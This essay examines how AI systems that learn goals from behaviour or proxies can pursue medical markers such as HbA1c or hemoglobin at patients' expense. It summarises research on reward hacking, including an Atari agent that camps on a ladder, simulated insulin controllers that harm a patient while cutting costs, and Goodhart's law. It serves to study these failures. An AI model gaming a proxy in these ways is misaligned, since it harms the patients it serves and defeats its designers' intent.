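Doctors often have different priorities from their patients. In two German studies in the 2020 review, patients and their doctors rated the importance of the same health problems. Their agreement was 0.18 in one study and 0.11 in the other, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one of the studies, patients were most likely to call a problem important if it affected them emotionally, and doctors if it had a poor prognosis. An AI system that learned only from doctors' decisions would therefore learn somewhat different aims from the patients' own.

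### Two explanations for the same behavior

Suppose an AI system observes thousands of people with diabetes. They take tablets, prick their fingers and inject insulin, and their doctors add another drug whenever HbA1c rises. The system has to work out what these people want so that it can help them. Researchers call this value learning: an AI system infers what people want from their behavior, choices or statements. It could go wrong as follows:

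1. Patients and doctors work to lower HbA1c.
2. They would do this if they wanted a low number for itself. They would also do it if they wanted healthy eyes, kidneys and arteries and believed that a low number protects them.
3. As long as they hold that belief, both explanations predict the same behavior.
4. However much of this behavior the system observes, it cannot tell which explanation is right.
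5. If it settles on the number anyway, it will keep lowering HbA1c in patients whom this no longer helps, or whom it harms.

The third premise is the most open to dispute, because patients often choose between the number and something else. A man who skips his insulin to enjoy lunch with friends might want a low blood sugar number for its own sake and want lunch more, so his choice doesn't prove that the number isn't his real goal. It only shows how strongly he wants it. To find out why he wants it, an observer needs to see what he does when his belief about the number changes and everything else stays the same.

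### How a common training method makes the mistake

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a widely used form of value learning ends up rewarding the marker itself rather than what the patient wants from it. In this method, researchers repeatedly show a person two short sequences of events and ask which one she prefers. They then fit a reward function to her answers, and the system will try to increase the score this function gives.

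In the simplest case, both sequences start in the same situation and last one step, so she is choosing between two results, A and B. People look ahead when they choose, so her probability of picking A is modeled as

P(A) = σ(V(A) − V(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

V is the total value of a result: what it is like in itself plus everything she expects to follow from it. But the training method assumes that she considers only r, what each result is like in itself:

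P(A) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

With enough of her answers, the method can match her choices only by setting r equal to V, apart from a constant. The method then counts all the later benefits she hopes A will bring as part of the value of A itself.

For example, let A be an HbA1c of 7 percent with insulin, and B an HbA1c of 9 percent without it. The injections make A 1 unit worse than B today, but the patient expects A to bring 3 units of better health later. Overall, A is worth 2 units more to her, so she picks it 88 percent of the time. The system then rates A as 2 units better in itself, when it is 1 unit worse.

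Now suppose she learns that, at her age, the lower number will bring no further benefit. The difference in value becomes −1, and she picks A only 27 percent of the time. The system still predicts 88 percent. A refusal is about six times as likely under the correct explanation as under the system's (73 percent against 12 percent). If the system could consider both, refusals by three such patients would favor the correct one by more than 200 to 1, whereas even a million choices made before the news would not have favored either.

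A system rewarded for the means may not reach the end, even though people usually pass through one on the way to the other. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, the system waits an average of 100 steps in a neutral state before it can enter an unpleasant intermediate state, which costs 1 point per step. From there it can move to the goal, which gives 20 points and returns it to the start. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per step.

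Suppose the learned reward function mistakenly gives the intermediate state 1 point instead of −1. The full cycle then appears to earn 0.21 points per step, while staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 1. So the system stays there forever and actually loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result. The researchers prove that mixing even a little of V into the reward has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

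They describe a real case from a 2018 study of Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, because the function rewarded being close to success. In their hypothetical medical example, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder learns from professional transcripts that it is good when a patient resists washing his hands for a minute. If the patient were cured, he would leave and the reward would stop, so the system keeps asking for one-minute pauses and never moves on to longer ones.

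Diabetes fits this model only loosely. The model requires a goal that the system can seldom revisit, but a patient can enjoy living independently every day. So the proof does not show that an AI managing HbA1c would produce the worst possible result. The AI could still make the simpler error, because its learned reward includes benefits that improving HbA1c may no longer bring.

### What doctors did when the belief changed

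CAST provides a natural experiment because it changed whether people believed that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives, but not how well encainide and flecainide suppressed them.

Doctors quickly cut back on the new drugs. Anderson and colleagues reported that sales had fallen by 75 percent by 1990, and *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* also reports a significant fall in flecainide's use. Guideline writers warned against flecainide even in kinds of heart disease that CAST had not studied. Cardiologists would have had much less reason to give up these drugs if they had wanted a clean heart recording for its own sake, because the drugs were so good at producing one.

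The experiment has two weaknesses. First, official warnings and fear of lawsuits could have reduced sales regardless of what doctors wanted. Second, the trial showed that the drugs did harm, not just that they failed to help. They caused about five extra deaths or cardiac arrests per 100 patients, so a doctor who stopped prescribing them might still have valued a clean recording a little, but not enough to accept that added risk.

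Advice on HbA1c is a cleaner test of whether doctors want the number for itself. *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* reports that most guidelines recommend an HbA1c below 7 percent for adults in general. For frail older people, the American Geriatrics Society suggests a target below 8 percent, and the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense recommend 8 to 9 percent. At the end of life, the advice is to stop measuring HbA1c routinely and to prevent only the symptoms of high or low glucose. A low HbA1c brings most of its benefit years later, so a dying patient has nothing to gain from it, but doctors who wanted the number for itself would have no reason to stop measuring it.

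Japanese guidelines set a lower limit for HbA1c as well as an upper one for some older patients, according to *Association between HbA1c status relative to individualized targets*. A reading below the lower limit can be a sign of overtreatment, particularly in patients who use insulin.

### When the number becomes the official goal

Institutions often record a target without the reason for it. Before ACCORD, a US quality measure rewarded care that brought patients' HbA1c below 7 percent. Its designers presumably wanted fewer complications, but the measure counted only the reading. A newly diagnosed 50-year-old with decades to benefit counted the same as a frail 74-year-old whose insulin made her faint. The measure was revised around the time of the trial, but years of medical records come from clinics that had a reason to pursue the old target. An AI system trained on those records would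 often encounter the target but rarely an explanation of its purpose.

People can also keep pursuing a target out of habit after the reason for it has gone. *Minimising harms of tight glycaemic control in older patients* reports that experts now widely regard an HbA1c target of 7 percent or lower as overtreatment in older adults, especially with insulin or a sulfonylurea. But *Assessment and prevention of hypoglycaemia in primary care among U.S. Veterans*, which examined recorded visits mostly by older patients with other illnesses, found that when HbA1c was already below 7 percent, doctors reduced or retimed drugs that can cause low blood sugar at only 13 percent of visits. Even among patients with a history of low blood sugar, the figure was 42 percent.

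Not all of those patients needed a change, but the researchers saw substantial inertia. An AI system could easily mistake that inertia for a preference and infer that doctors care more about a low HbA1c than about preventing fainting. When people change course after learning that a marker has misled them, that is good evidence of what they want. Carrying on is weaker evidence, because they may not have heard the news or got around to acting on it.

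### Can people come to want the number itself?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that simple metrics can replace the richer values they were meant to serve, which he calls value capture. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the example of someone who cares about health but measures step count. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases, but points out that proxies also help people make decisions when the real value is too hard to measure. A patient can't inspect her own arteries, so HbA1c helps her decide whether her treatment is working, even if she doesn't care about the number itself.

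Some evidence suggests that patients value the marker itself. *Personalized diabetes management* describes an experiment in which patients chose between treatments with different effects. They gave the most weight to avoiding severe low blood sugar, then to HbA1c, and then to the 10-year risk of a heart attack. The options listed heart attack risk separately, so patients who wanted a lower HbA1c only to protect their hearts should have given HbA1c no extra weight. But the patients may have wanted to prevent eye and kidney damage, which HbA1c also helps to predict.

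Value capture is therefore possible, and an AI system should not assume that every patient wants a good reading only as a means to better health. It could ask a patient whether she would still want a lower HbA1c if it did nothing for her health. If she would, she partly wants the number for its own sake, and the system should give that some weight. Most patients would probably say no, since few would inject insulin only to improve a lab result.

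A good reading can also reassure people. One patient interviewed by Tinetti's team was pleased that "my pressure is perfect." Peace of mind is a real benefit, but it depends on what the patient believes about the reading. In the 2020 review, a patient said high blood pressure was their biggest worry because it could strike without warning. If that patient learned that a drug lowered the reading but not the risk of stroke, the lower reading would no longer reassure them. A system that used the drug just to keep an unaware patient calm would be exploiting a false belief.

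### Why not simply ask?

Asking patients is the most direct solution, because they can give reasons that their behavior doesn't show. One patient in *Use of the Patient-Identified Top Health Priority in Care Decision-making* said, "I want less pain in my knees so that I can walk more," which names both the means (less pain) and the end (walking more). Of the 127 patients who named a health problem to work on, 65 percent connected it to a goal like this. A doctor or an AI system would have to ask the others a further question.

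Patients may give different answers when asked about their priorities a second time. *Health outcome prioritization to elicit preferences of older persons* (2011) tested the four-outcome scale on 81 people. Interviewers judged that 73 percent understood it well, but when people repeated the exercise, agreement between their answers was only poor to fair. Some may have changed their minds, and others may never have had a fixed order of priorities. An AI system that asked once and treated the answer as permanent would be too confident in it.

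Knowing a patient's aims also doesn't guarantee different care. *Patient Priorities–Aligned Care for Older Adults With Multiple Conditions* compared 264 patients who received either usual care or care organized around their stated priorities. The two groups did not differ significantly in treatment burden or in whether patients felt their care served their goals. An earlier study had linked the same approach to a lower burden. Neither study assigned patients at random, so it remains unclear whether the approach helps.

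A developer could test whether an AI system uses what patients tell it by describing two people with the same HbA1c, one of them frail and mainly afraid of another fall, and comparing the targets it recommends. If the targets were the same, the system would be basing them on HbA1c alone.

### Learning goals from doctors' notes

*Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) reports that most AI systems that learn to recommend treatment pursue goals that researchers wrote by hand, typically a mix of severity scores and survival. Some researchers have instead inferred the goals from doctors' decisions in intensive care, which assumes that those decisions are close to the best available. Researchers who used this method on cardiologists' decisions in 1988 would have concluded that suppressing extra heartbeats was a goal of good care.

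Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, instead used the summaries that doctors write when patients leave the hospital to decide what an AI should be rewarded for. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers had a language model read the summaries and score each patient's course from 1 (a sudden death that doctors might have prevented) to 5 (a good recovery). They trained a reward function on 25,370 intensive care stays so that stays with higher scores received higher total rewards.

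On 150 summaries, the language model agreed with three clinicians about as closely as they agreed with one another (0.91 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). The learned reward also captured more than survival. It correlated more strongly than a reward based only on survival with how well patients were doing at discharge (0.59 compared with 0.41) and with days free of organ support, such as a ventilator (0.48 compared with 0.38).

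The team then trained a system to recommend treatment using this reward. Patients whose treatment matched what the system would have recommended tended to recover faster and receive less treatment. A similar but weaker pattern appeared in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. But sicker patients need more treatment and recover more slowly, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. They acknowledge that their results do not show that following the system's advice would help.

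Notes contain more information than a single marker, but these scores reflect the judgment of doctors and researchers instead of the patients' own wishes. The language model's instructions rank every survivor above every patient who died, and class a move to hospice care as a poor outcome, alongside permanent dependence on a ventilator. That may be right for a patient who wanted to live as long as possible. But a patient who dreaded life on a ventilator and chose to die at home in hospice care would receive the same score as one who had the same fear and became permanently dependent on a ventilator.

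## Does optimizing a marker harder make the harm worse?

An AI system that treats lowering HbA1c as the goal may still help a patient whose glucose is dangerously high, even though a lower HbA1c is not her own goal. Any harm may appear only once the system becomes very good at lowering HbA1c. In mathematical models and simulations, optimizing a marker harder often turns a benefit into a harm, but not always. In drug trials, the size of a treatment's effect on the marker was a poor predictor of whether it harmed patients.

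### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording, that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Writers on AI call this Goodhart's law and apply it to any proxy. A proxy is a measure that someone optimizes in place of what they want, such as a surrogate endpoint in medicine.

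*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper does not discuss drug trials, but each variant has a plausible medical counterpart.

Regressional Goodhart comes from chance. An imperfect measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest readings also selects large errors. If the goal and the error vary equally, a case that scores 10 points above average on the measure will typically be only 5 points above average on the goal. In the pilot study for CAST, doctors selected patients with many extra heartbeats, some of whom were having more than usual that day, so many improved even on placebo. This kind of error makes a treatment look better than it is, but it cannot explain why a treatment killed people, because a higher reading still means a better expected result.

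In the extremal kind, the relation between measure and goal holds over the ordinary range and breaks down beyond it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in language models. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality, but strong optimization pushes the model toward kinds of answers that were rare in the data the score was based on. Blood glucose is a clear medical example, because lowering a very high level protects the patient, while lowering a normal level can cause loss of consciousness. The ACCORD trial, in which doctors aimed for a near-normal HbA1c and more patients died, may be another example, but this is contestable because the extra deaths seemed to be concentrated in patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7 percent. If low HbA1c had been lethal, the deaths should have been among the patients who reached it.

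Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher alters students' grades, which raises the grades without teaching the students anything. Niacin fits this well, since it raised HDL without preventing heart attacks. The CAST drugs and torcetrapib fit less well, because they killed patients, whereas altering a grade is only useless. These failures can still be called causal, because the treatment itself changed the relation between marker and survival, but the term then covers both useless and harmful drugs.

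The adversarial kind needs a second party with aims of its own. The standard story is that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The US quality measure that rewarded clinics for an HbA1c below 7 percent had a similar structure. Accelerated approval does too, since companies could often confirm a cancer drug's benefit with a second result on a surrogate. "Adversarial" may be too strong for both, because nobody has shown that the clinics or companies knowingly worked against patients.

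Only some of these failures get worse as the marker moves further. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72 percent and increased deaths, while evacetrapib raised it by 133 percent without increasing them. Lower blood pressure targets reduced deaths. A toxic drug harms patients through its other effects, which can't be judged from how far it moves the marker.

### How more selection can first help and then hurt

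*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the strength of optimization does matter. An AI system can give one of three responses to a question. Each response's score is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent an irrelevant feature, and response C has a lot of that feature.

| Response | How often the system ordinarily gives it | True quality | Score |
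|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In ordinary use, the score is a good guide. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88, and the average response has a quality of 0.74. But C has the highest score and the lowest quality, so a system that always chooses the highest-scoring response always chooses C.

Suppose instead that the system draws several responses at random and keeps the one with the highest score. With four draws, average quality rises to 0.84, because the system rarely draws only B. Quality then falls to 0.73 with 20 draws and 0.47 with 100, because C is almost always among them, yet the average score keeps rising. The same could happen in a search for drugs. A company that tests a handful of compounds may find one that improves the marker by treating the disease, while a company that screens thousands has more chances to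 find one that moves the marker by some unusual route.

This rise and fall is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy overstates the true value by the same amount everywhere, it still ranks every option correctly, so optimizing it harder does no damage. With other proxies, the true value falls immediately, or falls and then rises.

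El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often the two differ enormously. When enormous gaps are common enough, over-optimizing harms the goal, which they call the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, over-optimizing is useless but not harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form, in which the measure eventually stops carrying information about the goal but the goal still reaches its best value.

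### When the marker competes with the rest of health

Optimizing a proxy can also cause harm when the measurement is accurate, because the proxy leaves out things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valuable features and a proxy that counts only some of them. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. In the paper's example, a recommendation system produces advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Optimizing any two of these four features at first raised total value and later lowered it.

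Their first theorem is that if a system settles in a state with the highest possible proxy value, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest level there. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little and spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy value, so it could not have been at its highest.

Neth works through a case with two features. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the resource limit is

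2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither x nor y below zero

In medical terms, x could represent how well a patient's marker is controlled, and y the rest of her health. The limit would then reflect how much she has of what treatment uses up, such as time, money and tolerance for side effects. The total is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Maximizing x alone raises x to about 4.25 but drives y to zero, so the total ends at about 4.25 wherever the patient began.

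Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. A patient who starts at (3, 3) falls from 6 to 4.25, while one who starts at (2, 2) rises from 4 to 4.25. The table shows both patients, assuming that y falls only when the limit requires it.

| Marker (x) | True value, starting at (3, 3) | True value, starting at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 3.58 | 6.58 | 5.58 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
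| 4.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

At first the marker improves without harming the rest of health, because neither patient is yet at the limit. Near the end, raising x by only 0.25, from 4 to 4.25, lowers y by 2 units. The second patient finishes slightly better off than she started, but she would have been at 6 if treatment had stopped when x reached 4.

The example assumes that the marker and the rest of health compete for the same resources. They hardly compete when the treatment is a cheap tablet with few side effects, and a doctor could improve the marker a lot before the patient lost anything. An intensive insulin regimen fits the assumption better because it requires injections and monitoring and can cause fainting.

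### Neth's criticism of the theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness requires that, for any level of true value, the states that reach it within the resource limit, ignoring the features' minimum levels, form a closed and bounded set. This roughly means that no feature can rise or fall forever without true value dropping below that level.

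Neth objects that compactness does not guarantee harm. The theorem shows that optimization would be harmful if the minimum levels were low enough, but they may not be. The patient who starts at (2, 2) satisfies the compactness condition and still gains, because y cannot fall below zero.

In another respect the condition is too strong, because it excludes every case in which true value has a floor. If no outcome can be worse for a patient than, say, an early death, compactness fails and the theorem does not apply, even though a bad treatment can still harm her.

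Neth proposes two conditions to replace it:

- **Minimal Balance:** In every achievable state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then cannot lead to the best state.
- **Actual Balance:** Some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then ends in a state worse than the present one.

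Both patients meet the first condition, because the best state has y at 3.32. Only the patient who starts at (3, 3) meets the second. Her total is now 6, and with y at zero it can be at most 4.25. The other patient's total is now only 4, which is already below that maximum. Someone in fairly good health is therefore more likely to be harmed by treatment aimed only at a marker than someone in poor health. The clofibrate trial, in which healthy men had little to gain from lower cholesterol, is consistent with this.

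These results describe only the eventual outcome of optimization, not how quickly it arrives, and doctors seldom push a marker to its physical limit. Neth accepts that optimizing a proxy may help in the short run and suggests stopping once true value begins to fall, but someone has to notice the fall. In ACCORD, researchers needed more than 10,000 patients to detect such a fall.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the AI system's abilities. In its model, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes a fixed proxy causes a catastrophe unless its designers specified the goal in an astronomical amount of detail. But if the system's abilities are limited enough, a suitable proxy with much less detail can lead to better results than today's.

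### A simulated insulin controller

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early experiment on whether more capable systems do worse on the true goal. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score from its reward function. Reward hacking means scoring well on that function while doing worse on what the designers wanted. The researchers built nine faulty reward functions for four simulated tasks and mostly varied the size of the neural network that learned each task.

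One task was to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator based on one that the FDA has approved. Every five minutes, the controller received the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chose the next dose. Its reward was based on glycemic risk, a measure of how likely the patient was to have an episode of dangerously low blood sugar.

Larger networks reduced this risk more than smaller ones but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted that as a failure because they assumed a patient who could not easily afford treatment and wanted to minimize its expected cost. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so extra insulin saved money only if preventing one visit took fewer than about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall.

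The experiment shows that a system can get better at its assigned goal while doing worse on another goal that matters to someone. It does not show that a more capable controller damages health, since glycemic risk went down. Many patients would pay for a lower risk of losing consciousness, and the larger networks served them better. The assumed patient is realistic, because some people ration insulin to save money, but the finding depends on that choice of patient.

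As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine reward functions. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size. In a traffic simulation, for example, larger networks learned to stop a car from merging onto a highway, which raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck. The insulin controller showed no such sudden drop.

### A proxy that works until someone optimizes it

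Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking could occur even when the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, made this the basis of a definition. They start from a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking then requires two things:

1. Under the base policy, the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated.
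2. A system that optimizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

The first requirement excludes absurd proxies. Rewarding a system for the opposite of what you want gives bad results, but nobody would call that a hacked proxy. The second sets a threshold, so a system that merely falls short of the best possible result does not count. The example with three responses meets both requirements, because the correlation is 0.88 and optimization lowers quality from 0.74 to 0.4.

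A marker that predicts outcomes until doctors treat it has much the same structure. Before CAST, frequent extra heartbeats predicted death. Doctors in the trial then tried drugs until one suppressed the extra beats, which is a form of optimization, and patients on encainide and flecainide died more often than those on placebo. CAST therefore meets both requirements, while niacin meets only the first because it raised HDL without clearly harming patients. The comparison is loose in one way, because Laidlaw and colleagues measure correlation across the situations and actions one system encounters, whereas the medical correlations come from comparing different patients.

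Laidlaw and colleagues also used the insulin simulator but reversed the roles. Their proxy was the cost of treatment, and the true reward was the patient's health. This table gives the median health score in thousands, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Insulin controller | Health score |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained to cut costs, without restraint | −599.0 |
| Trained to cut costs, with a penalty for unusual doses | −74.8 |
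| Trained to cut costs, with a penalty for unusual combinations of patient state and dose | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on health | −43.4 |

The simulated patient was harmed in this version, so it is better evidence than Pan and colleagues' that optimizing a plausible proxy can injure someone. The mistake is also different, because a designer who tells a controller to save money on insulin has left health out of the goal, while a surrogate endpoint is at least meant to represent health.

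Penalizing unusual patient states worked much better than penalizing unusual doses, and recovered most of the improvement that training directly on health achieved. A controller can give slightly less insulin than usual at each step, so that no single dose looks strange, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Only the penalty on patient states catches this drift.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for this second approach. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and gains are in standard deviations, then

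gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

D measures how far the system's behavior departs from the base policy, and it is very large when the system often does things the base policy rarely does. In the three-response example, always giving response A makes D about 1, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.5 standard deviations. Always giving C makes D 49, and the formula allows a loss of up to 2.4 standard deviations. The actual loss is 2.2. A drug with a new mechanism is like response C, because doctors have almost no experience from ordinary care of what happens to patients who take it.

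### Training for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) build on this definition in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Many true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy, so their method trains the system to do as well as possible under whichever of those rewards it would do worst. In tests that included the insulin simulator, with cost again as the proxy, their method had better worst-case results than the earlier method and competitive results on the true reward.

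The method needs a value for the correlation, and the researchers acknowledge they have no principled way to choose it when the true reward is unknown. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. They also note that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their penalty by checking the true reward, which a designer could not do in practice. The insulin results above may therefore be better than a designer should expect. A drug company has a similar problem when it must judge how far to trust a marker before it knows the drug's effect on deaths.

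Another approach is to correct the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a system on a faulty reward function and compare its behavior with that of a trusted but mediocre system. Where the trusted system's behavior is preferred but the reward function scores it no higher, they mainly lower the reward for the bad behavior and leave the rest of the function alone. This needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. But they used a formula based on the true reward to make the comparisons, instead of asking people. A patient comparing two insulin controllers might prefer the one with fewer injections, and neither she nor her doctor could see which would better protect her kidneys 10 years later.

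## What have AI systems done when set to improve a health marker?

The insulin controllers in those experiments treated simulated patients. Developers have also built systems from real patients' records, and some already guide care. Nobody has shown that a deployed AI system improved a marker while increasing deaths, as the drugs in the CAST trial did, but few of the systems below have gone through a trial that could reveal such harm.

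| System | What its designers measure or reward | What patients need | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia dosing software | Hemoglobin in a target range, with little drug | Fewer strokes, longer life | Comparison of matched patients |
| Sepsis treatment advisers | Organ-failure score, lactate, sometimes survival | Survival and recovery | Estimates from old records |
| Care-program algorithm | Accurate prediction of costs | Help for the sickest | Audit of records |
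| AI-supported mammography | Cancers found | Fewer deaths from breast cancer | Randomized trial of detection |
| AI coaching for prediabetes | Weight, exercise, HbA1c | No diabetes or complications | Randomized trial of markers |

### Higher hemoglobin targets in kidney disease

Healthy kidneys make erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. Failing kidneys make too little, so almost all dialysis patients have anemia, a shortage of the oxygen-carrying protein hemoglobin. Doctors treat the anemia with manufactured versions of the hormone, such as epoetin alfa (approved by the FDA in 1989) and darbepoetin alfa.

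Untreated anemia goes with poor quality of life and more illness and death, according to *Optimal EPO dosing in hemodialysis patients using a non-linear model predictive control*. A normal hemoglobin therefore looked like a sensible goal. MDedge describes how kidney specialists pushed patients' average hemoglobin up year after year through the 1990s and early 2000s. Three large trials tested whether patients did better with a higher target:

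| Trial | Patients | Higher target | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit (1998) | 1,233 on dialysis, with heart disease | Hematocrit of 42% | Hematocrit of 30% | Stopped early, with more deaths under the higher target |
| CHOIR (2006) | 1,432 with kidney disease | Hemoglobin of 13.5 g/dL | 11.3 g/dL | Death, heart attack, heart failure or stroke in 17.5% and 13.5% |
| TREAT (2009) | 4,038 with kidney disease and diabetes | About 13 g/dL | Placebo, with the drug only below 9 g/dL | Death or cardiovascular event in 31.4% and 29.7% (not significant) |

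Hematocrit is the percentage of blood volume that red cells occupy. It is roughly three times the hemoglobin level in grams per deciliter (g/dL), so the first trial compared hemoglobin levels of about 14 and 10 g/dL. Mortality was 7 percentage points higher with the higher target after both one and two years, according to *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease Receiving Hemodialysis* (1998).

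In TREAT, as in ACCORD, the combined outcome obscured the most serious harm. There were 101 strokes on darbepoetin and 53 on placebo, about one extra stroke for every 42 patients treated. The American College of Cardiology's *Trial to Reduce Cardiovascular Events With Aranesp Therapy* (2010) also reports more blood clots. Patients on the drug needed fewer transfusions, but the summary still advises against routine use in people like those in the trial.

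Higher targets did not clearly cause harm in every trial. *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* reports that in CREATE, 58 patients with a hemoglobin target of 13 to 15 g/dL had a first cardiovascular event, compared with 47 patients with a target of 10.5 to 11.5, a difference that chance could explain. But in a meta-analysis of the first trial and eight later ones, described in *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009), higher targets led to more clotting events and more deaths.

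Nobody has established why. Within the treatment groups, the trials did not find that patients who reached a higher hemoglobin died more often, so the cause may have been the large doses doctors used to reach that level rather than the level itself. But doctors give the largest doses to patients who respond poorly, and as in ACCORD, those patients may already be sicker.

In June 2011, the FDA advised doctors to use the lowest dose of ESAs (anemia drugs such as epoetin) that reduces the need for transfusions, according to NEJM's *FDA Recommends More-Conservative Dosing of ESAs* (2011). It also removed the hemoglobin target of 10 to 12 g/dL from the drugs' labels, according to Drug Topics' *FDA calls for changes in ESA dosing*. The 2024 label for one brand of epoetin, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, warns of more deaths and strokes with targets above 11 g/dL. It also states that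 no trial has found a target, dose or dosing strategy without these risks, and that nobody has shown that the drug improves fatigue or quality of life.

### Software that doses to a hemoglobin target

Kidney clinics now use software to choose doses of these same drugs. One such program, the Anemia Control Model, comes from the dialysis company Fresenius Medical Care. More than 100 dialysis centers have adopted it since 2013, according to *Transforming nephrology through artificial intelligence*. Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues (2024), in *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk*, describe how it produces a suggestion each month:

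1. A neural network predicts how the patient's hemoglobin would respond to different doses of the drug and of iron, based on her recent blood tests and past doses.
2. A reward function scores each dose. The score is higher if hemoglobin is likely to reach the target and lower if that takes a lot of the drug.
3. The program suggests the dose with the highest score, and a kidney specialist accepts or rejects it.

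This score doesn't count strokes or deaths, but its penalty on drug use may protect patients from them. A program rewarded only for reaching the target would keep raising the dose in patients who respond poorly. The FDA's label warns against this because higher doses are unlikely to help these patients and may increase their risks. If large doses caused the deaths in the trials, a program that reaches a modest target with less of the drug could be safer than ordinary care.

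If high hemoglobin caused the deaths, safety depends on the target people give the program. *Digital Health Support* reports that such software keeps hemoglobin between 10 and 12 g/dL. This range is below the higher targets in the trials, but its top exceeds the 11 g/dL in the FDA's warning. Doctors learned from randomized trials, not from the software, that a normal hemoglobin is a bad goal, and could then choose a lower target.

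Earlier studies of the Anemia Control Model mostly measured hemoglobin and drug doses. They found that more patients reached the hemoglobin target, with less fluctuation and smaller doses. Garbelli and colleagues counted hospital admissions and deaths. They matched 1,950 patients whose doctors had usually followed the program with 1,950 similar patients at clinics that did not use it. Over the next year, the first group had 74.3 admissions per 100 patient-years, compared with 86.7 in the second.

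The hazard ratio for death was 0.93, with a P value of 0.51, which corresponds to a confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 1.15. Taken at face value, that makes a large increase in deaths unlikely and leaves open whether the program saves any lives. But there are three reasons for caution:

- **Different dialysis:** About 75 percent of the program's patients received hemodiafiltration, a form of dialysis that removes more waste, compared with 20 percent of the others. The researchers could not adjust for this, because clinics that used the program were largely the ones that offered this treatment.
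- **Selected patients:** The first group included only patients whose doctors accepted more than 65 percent of the suggestions. Doctors may follow a program more readily when a patient is stable, and matching can correct only for differences that appear in the records.
- **Commercial interest:** Fresenius makes the program, runs the clinics and employs the researchers.

*Transforming nephrology through artificial intelligence* mentions that users have reported no safety concerns in 10 years. But as with the CAST drugs, doctors could easily miss a few extra deaths, because strokes and deaths are common in dialysis patients anyway.

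### Rewards for treating sepsis

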